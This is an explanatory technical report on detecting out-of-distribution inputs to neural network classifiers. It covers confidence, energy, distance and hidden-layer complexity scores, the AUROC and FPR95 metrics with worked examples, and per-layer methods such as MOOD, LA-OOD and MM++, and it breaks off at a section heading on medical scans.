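# Flagging out-of-distribution inputs by the complexity of hidden-layer features, and human review of the flags

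## What it means to flag an input as unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike the data used to train a machine-learning model. The model is usually a classifier, a neural network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It does this even for inputs that belong to none of the classes, so a deployed system needs a separate way to notice them. Most detectors compute one number per input and flag the input when that number crosses a threshold. Some compute it from the network's output, and others from the hidden layers before the output. A few of those that use hidden layers measure how complex the activity there is, for example how many directions it spans or how sharply it changes from one layer to the next. In many settings, a person then inspects the flagged inputs.

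Out-of-distribution detection is closely related to anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the four fields share much of their method, although researchers had mostly pursued them separately.

### Activations, and confidence without a basis

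A neural network passes its input $x$ through a series of layers $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_L$. In the notation of Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, layer $l$ outputs

$$a_l = (f_l \circ \dots \circ f_1)(x).$$

These numbers are the layer's activations. The layers between the input and the final output are the hidden layers. In an image classifier the early ones respond to edges and simple textures, the later ones to parts of objects and whole categories. The final layer outputs one number per class, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

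$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

The largest of these is what people usually mean by the network's confidence.

A classifier's output probabilities sum to one over its training classes for any input, with no option for "none of these." Training also does not push the network to learn features beyond those that separate its classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown a picture of an airplane. If the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence, though an airplane looks like neither.

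Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that high confidence far from the training data is nearly unavoidable in ReLU networks, a very common design whose units replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, so once an input is far enough out in a given direction, the logits change linearly with distance. The gap between the largest logit and the rest nearly always keeps widening, and the exponential in the softmax turns a wide gap into near certainty.

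### Which inputs count as OOD

For the cat-dog classifier, a new photograph of a dog from the same source as the training photographs is an in-distribution (ID) input. The airplane is an OOD input through semantic shift, because it belongs to a class outside the training set. A badly blurred dog is an example of covariate shift, because it has an unfamiliar appearance but belongs to a familiar class. In the usual notation, also used in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026), covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, but not the relation of label to input, $p(y \mid x)$.

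Researchers disagree on whether the blurred dog is OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the standard benchmark for image classifiers, counts it as ID because a good classifier should still recognise a dog. Anthony and colleagues count some covariate shifts as OOD, including skin photographs with a clinician's ink markings, because the ink makes the classifier less accurate. Flagging such an image is therefore an error in the first benchmark but a success in the second.

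OOD inputs also range from near to far. For the cat-dog classifier, a fox is near OOD and a handwritten digit is far OOD. Some researchers define the distinction by resemblance to the training data. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD datasets also differ plainly in style. Zhang and colleagues could not sort by resemblance for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so they sorted the test datasets by how poorly existing detectors did on them. Under their definition, the common finding that near OOD is harder to detect is automatically true.

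### From activations to action

Detection with human review runs through six steps.

1. The network processes the input, and the detector records the activations of one or more layers.
2. A formula turns the activations into an OOD score.
3. The detector compares the score with a threshold. Engineers rarely have examples of the OOD inputs they will meet, so they usually place the threshold using ID inputs alone, at the point where 95% of them pass.
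4. An input beyond the threshold gets a flag. Any other input receives the classifier's ordinary answer.
5. A reviewer inspects the flagged input and decides what it is.
6. Somebody acts on that decision, for instance by replacing the classifier's answer, discarding the input or collecting more data like it.

In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) give the example of a classifier trained on brain scans from healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. A scan from a patient with some other disease should trigger a flag so that a specialist reads it, instead of the classifier assigning it to one of its two classes.

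If the rule in step 3 passes 95% of ID inputs, it flags the other 5% however good the score is, and a reviewer has to spend time on each of them.

### AUROC and FPR95 on ten scores

Researchers compare detectors mainly by two numbers, both easy to compute by hand. Suppose a detector gives ten invented inputs the following scores, where a higher score means a more unfamiliar input.

| Inputs | OOD scores |
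|---|---|
| Five ID inputs | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Five OOD inputs | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs, and the OOD input scores higher in all but two, because the ID input at 7 outranks the OOD inputs at 5 and 6. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%. *In or Out?* (2023) specifies that a tie counts as half a correct pair.

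FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be just above 7. Two of the five OOD inputs, those at 5 and 6, fall below it and pass as ID, so FPR95 is 40%.

The same detector thus has an AUROC of 92% but misses two in five OOD inputs. AUROC covers every threshold, while a detector in use has only one, and a few high-scoring ID inputs can raise it. The gap also appears outside invented examples. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite FPR95 values between 60% and 96% on the first OpenOOD benchmark. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare OOD inputs are in use, although that rarity largely determines what share of a reviewer's flags are mistaken.

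FPR stands for "false positive rate", which can refer to either of two opposite errors. Most of this literature treats ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, as Vishwakarma and colleagues state explicitly. A reviewer would use the term for a flag on an ordinary input, and some researchers do too. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, uses the term for the share of normal inputs that set off an alarm once the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. On the ten scores above, catching 95% of the OOD inputs means catching all five. The threshold must then drop to 5, which leaves one ID input above it, at 7, so the "false positive rate" is 20% instead of the earlier 40%.

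*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers cite each other while switching between the two calculations without saying so. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), uses both in one paragraph, first defining the measure as OOD inputs mistaken for ID and then describing it as a propensity for false alarms. AUROC is unaffected, because swapping the two classes and reversing the scores does not change which pairs are ranked correctly. For everything else, this report uses two clearer terms in place of "false positive" from here on. A missed OOD input is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID. A false flag is an ID input that it flags as OOD. FPR95 always means the share of OOD inputs that are missed.

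### The scores that others have to beat

Almost every experiment uses the same four scores as comparisons. Papers differ on whether a higher score means a more familiar or a more unfamiliar input, so here a higher value always means more unfamiliar.

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. The OOD score is simply the confidence with its sign reversed:

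$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c p_c.$$

A confidence score can detect noise even when the model is 91% confident on it, because detection needs only a difference in rank. Real digits usually got even higher confidence, so the AUROC for noise against digits was 90%. The score did worse when unfamiliar inputs resembled familiar ones. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, AUROC was 80% on tweets and 61% on blog posts.

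Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back to the logits and used their energy,

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{z_i / T},$$

where $T$ is a constant, usually 1. Large logits give low energy. With $T = 1$ the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit. For ID inputs the first of these tends to be low and the second high, so they partly cancel and the softmax loses information that the energy keeps. In one pair of images, an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph (CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten classes) and a house number from another dataset, the softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six OOD datasets the change of score cut average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, while AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%.

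The other two scores use hidden activations, typically those of the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. Write $\phi(x)$ for these. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the average activations $\mu_c$ of each training class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the activations vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

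$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

The inverse matrix rescales each direction, so a difference along a direction where training inputs vary a lot has little effect on the score. This is sensible on average but sometimes a mistake. Anthony and colleagues tested the score on a classifier of reddish skin lesions and found an AUROC 31.5% higher for images marked in red ink than for images marked in black, although black looks less like a lesion. They trace the effect to colour differences lying along high-variance directions, which the formula discounts.

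Fitting averages and a covariance matrix assumes that each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the activations and rejected that assumption. Their own score does without it. They scale every activation vector to length one, $u = \phi(x)/\lVert \phi(x) \rVert$, and measure the distance from the new input to its $k$-th nearest training input:

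$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert.$$

With $k = 50$ on CIFAR-10 this missed 29% of OOD inputs on average, against 38% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network.

Zhang and colleagues ran all four under one protocol. Their AUROC values, in percent, make a useful yardstick for any newer score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
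|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

The nearest-neighbour method scores highest in three of the four columns. In the fourth, near OOD on ImageNet, the 2016 baseline scores slightly higher than the energy, and the Mahalanobis distance is not far above chance. Good results on small images evidently do not automatically carry over to ImageNet.

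### Three things called complexity

The word "complexity" has at least three meanings in this field, and they belong to different objects.

Input complexity is a property of the raw input, before any network processes it. A common measure is compressed file size. For example, a photograph of gravel compresses far less than a photograph of clear sky.

Feature complexity is a property of the activations that one input produces in one network. One measure is effective rank, which counts the directions that a set of activations substantially uses. Another is local intrinsic dimension (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a point. Random static has a very large compressed file size, but the number of directions its activations fill also depends on the network and the layer.

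The third meaning applies to a single learned feature, in the sense of one direction in activation space that responds to something in particular. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured how much computation the network needs to extract such a feature. They took 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of an ImageNet classifier and checked, at each of $n$ layers, how well a simple linear readout could already predict the feature's value $v$. Their measure is

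$$K(v, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{l=1}^{n} I(a_l \to v),$$

where $I(a_l \to v)$ is the information about $v$ that the linear readout can recover from layer $l$. A feature that is readable from the first layers onward has a low $K$. One that becomes readable only near the end has a high $K$. Detectors of colour, such as grass green or sky blue, came out simple, and detectors of ears, curves and other shapes or parts came out complex. Because Fel and colleagues computed $K$ over thousands of images, it describes the network's repertoire. It gives no score to an individual input unless one also looks at which features that input activates.

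Only feature complexity is directly an OOD score taken from the hidden layers, and it is the less common kind of hidden-layer score. Most detectors that use hidden activations measure how far they lie from the training activations, or how densely the training activations surround them. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) and *CORE* (2026) both describe all hidden-activation detectors this way. Of the 40 detectors that Anthony and colleagues compared, 17 use hidden activations as their main signal. Most of the 17 are distance or density scores, and none measures effective rank, LID or the graph of connections between layers.

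Complexity scores are not new. Lee and colleagues compared their Mahalanobis score with one called LID, which was then the leading way to detect adversarial inputs (images altered slightly to fool a classifier). When both scores were set to accept 95% of normal inputs, the Mahalanobis score caught 95.8% of the inputs from one strong attack on CIFAR-10, and LID caught 82.9%.

Distance-based and complexity-based methods both assume that atypical activations are a sign of an OOD input, which Li and colleagues dispute. The first measure how far an input's activations are from the training activations, and the second measure how many directions the activations fill. An input can be far from all training activations and still fill an ordinary number of directions, or be close to them with an unusual arrangement. A greater distance always counts as more unfamiliar, but the rank or dimension of unfamiliar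 inputs may be higher or lower than that of ID inputs. Only measurement on the network in question can show whether the threshold belongs above or below the ID scores.

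## Why different layers catch simple and complex unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier loses information between input and output. Its early layers still hold a picture's colours and textures, because all the later features depend on them. By the last hidden layer, most of the remaining information is what separates the known classes. *MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) connects this loss to overconfidence. Towards the end of training, the activations of each class cluster around the class average, an effect called neural collapse, and OOD inputs can fall close to the same averages.

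Suppose the cat-dog classifier receives a plain blue square. An early layer makes the square easy to spot, because no photograph of an animal is one colour throughout and has no texture. The last hidden layer responds mainly to things like ears and snouts. The square has neither, so its activations there may look quite ordinary. A fox is harder to spot in the early layers, because its fur and the grass behind it resemble those in the training photographs. Only the layers that respond to the shape of a whole head help much to distinguish it from cats and dogs. "Simple" and "complex" here refer to the complexity of the input.

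In *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found this pattern by attaching 13 detectors at successive depths of VGG-16, an image classifier they had trained on CIFAR-10. The first seven detectors accounted for most of the detected flat colours, textures and house numbers. The last two accounted for most of the detected photographs of scenes from the LSUN dataset and varied objects from Tiny ImageNet. The best single layer was the fifth for house numbers and the last for LSUN.

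Detection performance rises and falls with depth, though. On a mixture of all five OOD datasets, AUROC was 60% at the first layer, 90% at the third, 66% at the ninth and 92% at the thirteenth. With CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) as the training data, AUROC was 84% at the third layer, 38% at the twelfth, which is worse than guessing, and 73% at the last. Three of the five datasets in the mixture are simple, which favours the early layers.

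### Why generative models favour simple images

Simple images also cause trouble in generative models, and work on that problem produced the measure of input complexity that later detectors use. A generative model learns without class labels which inputs are probable, and gives each input a likelihood $p(x)$. It often gives unfamiliar inputs a high likelihood when it should give them a low one. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and used low likelihood as the OOD score. The AUROC on images of house numbers was 8.3%, which means that if you pick a house number and a CIFAR-10 photograph at random, the house number has the higher likelihood more than nine times out of ten. Images of a single flat colour had the highest average likelihood of all, and random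 noise had the lowest.

To check whether input complexity was responsible, they simplified noise images by averaging the pixels over blocks two pixels wide, then four, and so on up to 32, which leaves one flat colour. The likelihood kept rising as the images got simpler. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was below −0.9 across their datasets. File size alone would have detected OOD inputs about as well as the model did.

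Their correction subtracts the compressed size:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the losslessly compressed image, both terms are in bits per pixel value, and a higher $S$ means a more unfamiliar input. The subtraction makes sense because a compressor is itself a kind of probability model, one that suits images in general. The score therefore compares how many bits the specialised model needs for an image with how many the general one needs. Take some invented numbers. For a flat blue image the trained model might need 1.0 bit and the compressor 0.1, so $S = 0.9$. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph the two might need 3.3 and 4.5 bits, so $S = -1.2$. The likelihood alone ranks the blue image as the more familiar of the two, and the correction reverses the order.

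The table gives AUROC in percent for two generative models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction.

| OOD images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 2.4 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
| House numbers | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 62.1 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
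| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |

The correction almost completely fixes detection of the simple datasets. It helps much less with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which resemble the training data in detail but differ in content. Even the 73.6% for CIFAR-100 is probably too high, because Serrà and colleagues took their ID scores from the training images. In the same comparison, held-out CIFAR-10 photographs got an AUROC of 61.8% even though they are not OOD.

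Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, had proposed a different explanation. In high dimensions, the region of highest density may contain hardly any samples. For example, a vector of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, one for each value in a 32 × 32 colour image, nearly always has a length close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, although the density is highest at length zero. They therefore test whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, and count an unusually high likelihood against the input as much as an unusually low one.

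Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, found failures in both approaches. They studied normalizing flows, the family to which Glow belongs. A flow maps each image $x$ to a vector $z$, and its log-likelihood has two parts:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log \lvert \det J(x) \rvert.$$

The second part measures how much the mapping stretches space around the image. As Osada and colleagues simplified images, $z$ moved towards the dense centre of its distribution and the stretching increased, so both parts went up. For images of house numbers, $z$ was just close enough to the centre to have a length near 55.4, as it does for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A typicality test based on that length got an AUROC of 48% on the house numbers.

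In experiments by Osada and colleagues with a model trained on CIFAR-10, the compressed-size correction scored 94% on house numbers but only 53% on faces and 36% on Tiny ImageNet. When the model was trained on house numbers instead, the correction scored 8% on CIFAR-10. Most photographs are more complex than house numbers, and subtracting their large file sizes apparently lowered their scores too much. Osada and colleagues got better results by treating file size and likelihood as separate variables and flagging unusual combinations of the two. With this method, one flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored at least 92% on every OOD dataset, although the same design trained on house numbers scored below 60% on photographs of towers.

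The problem also occurs in diffusion models, which are newer generative models that create images by removing noise in stages. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports a strong effect of input complexity in these models.

### Choosing a layer from the file size

*MOOD* (multi-level out-of-distribution detection; Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021) uses compressed size for a different purpose. Its network has $k = 5$ classifiers, called exits, attached at increasing depths, and each input leaves at one of them.

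1. Compress the image losslessly, for example as a PNG file, and count the bits $L(x)$.
2. Divide by the largest compressed size among the ID images, $L_{\max}$, and pick the exit
$$I(x) = \min\left(\left\lceil k \, \frac{L(x)}{L_{\max}} \right\rceil, k\right).$$
3. Run the network as far as that exit and compute the energy $E_i(x)$ of its logits.
4. Subtract the average energy of ID images at the same exit, $s(x) = E_i(x) - \overline{E}_i$. A higher value means a more unfamiliar input.
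5. Flag the input if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold that 95% of ID images pass. Otherwise return that exit's class prediction.

For instance, if the largest ID image compresses to 2,400 bytes and a new one to 700, then $5 \times 700/2400 \approx 1.46$, which rounds up to 2, so the new image goes to exit 2. An image more complex than any ID image goes to the last exit.

Step 4, the "adjusted energy score", subtracts each exit's average energy so that one threshold works for all five exits. Energy tracks an input's log-density only up to a constant that differs between exits, so a raw energy of −8 could be normal at one exit and unusual at another. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the adjustment lowered FPR95 from 60.4% to 57.1%.

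File size here only determines which layer the detector reads. A small file does not make an image more suspicious, which avoids the main difficulty with likelihoods. Lin and colleagues did not use the network's own confidence to choose the exit because the network is trained without OOD inputs, which makes its confidence a poor guide to where they are easiest to detect. When they tried a greedy rule that flags an input at the first exit where its score crosses that exit's threshold, FPR95 rose to 66.4%.

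Over ten OOD datasets, early exits worked best for simple images, such as small greyscale photographs of clothes, and deep exits worked best for complex scenes. Choosing the exit by file size mainly made *MOOD* faster, cutting computation by 22% on average and by 71% on the simplest dataset. The benefit for detection was small. With CIFAR-100 as ID, *MOOD* had an average AUROC of 85.1%, compared with 84.5% for always using the last exit, 85.3% for always using the fourth, and 83.0% for choosing an exit at random.

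### One detector per layer

The detector of Wang and colleagues, LA-OOD, runs all the layers and keeps the most alarming result. At each layer it uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around a single set of examples, here the activations of the training images. With $a_l(x)$ for the activations of input $x$ at layer $l$, the score is

$$C_l(x) = \rho_l - \sum_i \alpha_i \, e^{-\gamma \lVert a_l(x_i) - a_l(x) \rVert^2}, \qquad s(x) = \max_l C_l(x).$$

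The sum runs over training images $x_i$, and training determines the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $\rho_l$. Each exponential is close to one when the new input's activations are near those of the training image $x_i$ and close to zero when they are far away. An input whose activations are far from those of every training image therefore has a score near $\rho_l$, which is positive, and a positive score means OOD.

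To keep the computation manageable, Wang and colleagues average each channel of a layer over the whole image and put the results on a common scale. They use artificial outliers made from the training data to set $\gamma$, which controls how tightly the SVM boundary fits, so the method needs no real OOD examples. They also fine-tune the classifier together with the SVMs.

The AUROC values below, in percent, are for VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100.

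| OOD images | Maximum softmax probability | LA-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 62.66 | 96.71 |
| Textures | 75.75 | 93.28 |
| House numbers | 75.43 | 87.07 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.10 | 80.57 |
| LSUN scenes | 73.00 | 72.48 |

The gain shrinks as the images get more complex and disappears on LSUN. On other networks trained on CIFAR-100, the method does clearly worse on LSUN, with 65% against 76% on ResNet-34 and 70% against 76% on DenseNet-100. A likely cause is that the method takes the maximum score across layers, so a single early layer can raise the score of an ordinary image that merely has odd colours, while the early layers do little to help detect complex OOD images.

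Because early layers are sensitive to texture, a detector that reads them can also do well on a benchmark by picking up traces of resizing. When Wang and colleagues shrank the OOD photographs with linear interpolation, a common resizing method, jagged artefacts made the photographs easy to detect, so the team switched to a smoother method.

LA-OOD also gives reviewers two aids for judging a flag. The first is a confusion score, the sum of $C_l(x)$ over all layers. A sum near zero suggests that the layers disagree and the verdict may be wrong. In a test with CIFAR-10 as ID, 99.8% of ID images had a negative sum, with an average of −0.16. Images of house numbers averaged 0.02, so many of their verdicts are doubtful by this measure. The second aid is a heatmap made with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected an output. Wang and colleagues put the heatmaps of an early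 and a late detector side by side so that a reviewer can see what set off the flag. The early one tends to highlight colour and texture, and the late one objects and scenes. They illustrated the tool with examples but did not test it with reviewers.

### Choosing layers by entropy

More recent methods choose a set of layers in advance, using only ID inputs. Several choose the layers by entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its possible values, but still score each input by a confidence or a distance. There is no rule that OOD inputs have higher or lower entropy.

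Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, worked mainly with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, and the strength of the best match serves as a confidence. Normally this comparison uses only the last layer. Meza De la Jara and colleagues make it at every layer and then average the confidences over some combination of layers $\mathcal{C}$, which must include the last. For each combination they collect the averages for a set of unlabelled ID images, sort them into a histogram, and compute

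$$H(\mathcal{C}) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. The combination with the lowest entropy wins, on the assumption that tightly bunched ID scores leave more room for OOD scores to stand apart.

The last layer was usually the best single layer, and the gains came from adding others to it. With ImageNet as ID, adding layers cut the share of OOD inputs that one version of CLIP missed at the usual threshold from 42.3% to 30.7%. The share fell from 57% to 26% for textures but rose from 37% to 46% for scenes from the SUN dataset. For a larger CLIP model, the overall share hardly changed, from 37.2% to 37.1%.

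It is less clear that selecting by entropy is responsible for the results. A detector that gave every input the same score would have the lowest possible entropy and would detect nothing. In the paper's comparison of selection rules, random combinations did about as well on average, though their results varied much more between draws. Selecting by entropy seems to help more by avoiding bad combinations than by finding especially good ones.

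The histogram is also unreliable when ID images are scarce. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to medical images, with fewer than a thousand ID brain scans. Changing the number of bins changed which layers the method selected, and performance dropped by as much as 19.3%. They therefore average the entropy computed with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins. They also found that the best depth depends on the kind of image. Early layers did best on microscope images of tissue, which differ mostly in texture, and middle layers did best on brain scans.

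Averaging the entropies raised AUROC on near-OOD brain scans from 50% to 97% with a model called BioMedCLIP. The method did poorly on near-OOD tissue images, with an AUROC of 55% with another model and 36% with BioMedCLIP, compared with 53% using BioMedCLIP's last layer alone.

*MM++* computes its entropy from the activations themselves. For each layer $l$, Hossain and colleagues take the covariance matrix of the training activations within each class, pooled over classes. Its eigenvalues give the variance along each independent direction. Dividing them by their sum gives shares $q_{l,i}$, and with $D_l$ for the number of dimensions in the layer,

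$$H_l = \sum_i q_{l,i} \ln \frac{1}{q_{l,i}}, \qquad \Delta_l = \frac{H_{l-1}}{D_{l-1}} - \frac{H_l}{D_l}.$$

The entropy density drop, $\Delta_l$, is the decrease in entropy per dimension from one layer to the next. Suppose a layer has four dimensions with equal variance. Its entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, or 0.35 per dimension. If one direction in the next layer holds 97% of the variance and the other three hold 1% each, the entropy is 0.17, or 0.04 per dimension, so the drop is about 0.30. A large drop marks a layer where the network abruptly discards variation within classes.

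Dividing by $D_l$ does not fully remove the effect of width. If variance is perfectly even, a layer of 96 dimensions has an entropy density of 0.048, and one of 192 dimensions has 0.027. Entropy density can therefore drop as a network's layers widen, even without compression.

*MM++* always keeps the penultimate layer and, in its standard form, adds the one earlier layer with the largest positive drop. It scales each layer's activations to length one, joins them into a single vector $\phi(x)$, and scores an input by the squared Mahalanobis distance from $\phi(x)$ to the nearest class average. Because one covariance matrix covers both layers, an input can score high for an unusual combination of activations even if each layer's activations look normal separately.

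The fairest comparison is with the same distance computed on the penultimate layer alone, with its features also scaled to length one. With ImageNet as ID, average AUROC rose from 89.8% to 92.2% and FPR95 fell from 46.9% to 36.0%. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, AUROC rose from 80.2% to 83.9%. A competing method that combines distances from many layers and fine-tunes the classifier had a higher AUROC on ordinary ImageNet, 94.3%.

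Most of the improvement on artificially corrupted images came from a more stable way of estimating the covariance matrix. The single-layer distance had an AUROC of 74.9%. Adding the selected layer raised it to 76.1%, and the more stable estimate then raised it to 84.4%. Hossain and colleagues argue that the better estimate works because the selection has already removed noisy layers.

The results for *MM++* also depend on what counts as OOD. It gains most on corrupted, restyled or newly collected pictures of ImageNet classes. OpenOOD v1.5 treats such covariate shift as ID, so it would count many of those flags as errors. On unfamiliar classes the results are mixed. With one network, AUROC rose from 75% to 89% on corrupted images but fell from 96% to 87% on OpenImage-O, a collection of objects outside the ImageNet classes.

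### Using every layer, or choosing again for each image

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) don't use entropy in *Prototype Fusion*. At each of several layers, they average the activations for each class and find the class average closest in direction to the new input's activations. The OOD score is one minus the mean of these similarities, with all layers weighted equally. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, this method reached an average AUROC of 95.0%, compared with 92.7% for a method that puts one-class SVMs at different depths, as LA-OOD does. On RegNet, an ImageNet network, it came second, 3.5 points behind a method that caps extreme activations. Its good results with equal weights also suggest that much of the benefit comes from using several layers, however they are chosen.

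A fixed set still uses the same layers for the blue square and the fox. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026) chooses layers for each image, as *MOOD* did, but uses a small trained network called a router instead of the file size. The router picks from a list of layer combinations that all include CLIP's last layer. With ImageNet as ID, its FPR95 was 18.9%, against 30.7% for the fixed combination from *Mysteries of the Deep* and about 33.5% for the best fixed combination on the router's list.

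The router needs examples of what to reject. De la Jara and colleagues collect them by searching Wikimedia Commons for things outside the ImageNet classes, and use them only in training. When they replaced these images with crops of the in-distribution images, FPR95 rose to 26.7%, so some of the advantage depends on having outside examples.

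## Scores from the rank and dimension of hidden activations

*MM++* chooses layers using an entropy computed from each layer's activations over the whole training set. The same calculation on a single input's activations gives effective rank, a measure of feature complexity that can serve as an OOD score. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) also measures feature complexity, but it is computed from the distances between the input and its neighbours.

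### From a feature map to effective rank

Convolutional layers, the usual building blocks of image classifiers, output a feature map. It has $C$ channels, each a grid of $H \times W$ numbers that records how strongly one kind of pattern appears at each position. Lay each grid out as a single row, and the map becomes a matrix $X$ with $C$ rows and $HW$ columns. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this matrix as a sum,

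$$X = \sum_i s_i \, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Each term is a fixed mix of channels, $u_i$, spread across the image in a spatial pattern, $v_i$. The singular value $s_i$ is the term's strength, and the singular values together form the spectrum.

Take two channels and two positions:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

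In the left matrix, both positions activate the channels in the same proportions, so one term is enough and the singular values are 3.16 and 0. In the right matrix, each position activates a different channel, and the singular values are 2 and 2. An image of a plain blue square gives a matrix close to the left one because almost every part of it produces nearly the same activations, while an image of a dog on grass needs more terms.

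To summarise a spectrum in one number, turn the singular values into shares of the total energy and take the entropy $H$ of the shares. Effective rank is the exponential of that entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \text{effective rank} = e^{H}.$$

With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the spectral entropy is 0.17 and the effective rank is about 1.2. Four equal shares give an entropy of 1.39 and an effective rank of 4. Doubling every activation leaves the shares unchanged, so effective rank does not depend on how strongly the network responds overall. The definition is not specific to images, and researchers also track similar spectra from layer to layer in language models.

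Papers differ on whether to square the singular values when computing effective rank. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does not square them, which changes the effective rank of the spectrum from 1.2 to 2.2. A threshold set under one convention therefore does not carry over to the other.

That paper also computes effective rank from pixel brightness, which makes it a measure of input complexity. It uses the result to weight the reference images in a score built from Gaussian functions. When the training data were CIFAR-10, the weights lowered AUROC on near-OOD images from 88.6% to 77.0%. Dividing each weight by its class average brought AUROC back to 88.5%, so the drop apparently came from some classes having more detailed images than others.

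### A spectral signature for medical scans

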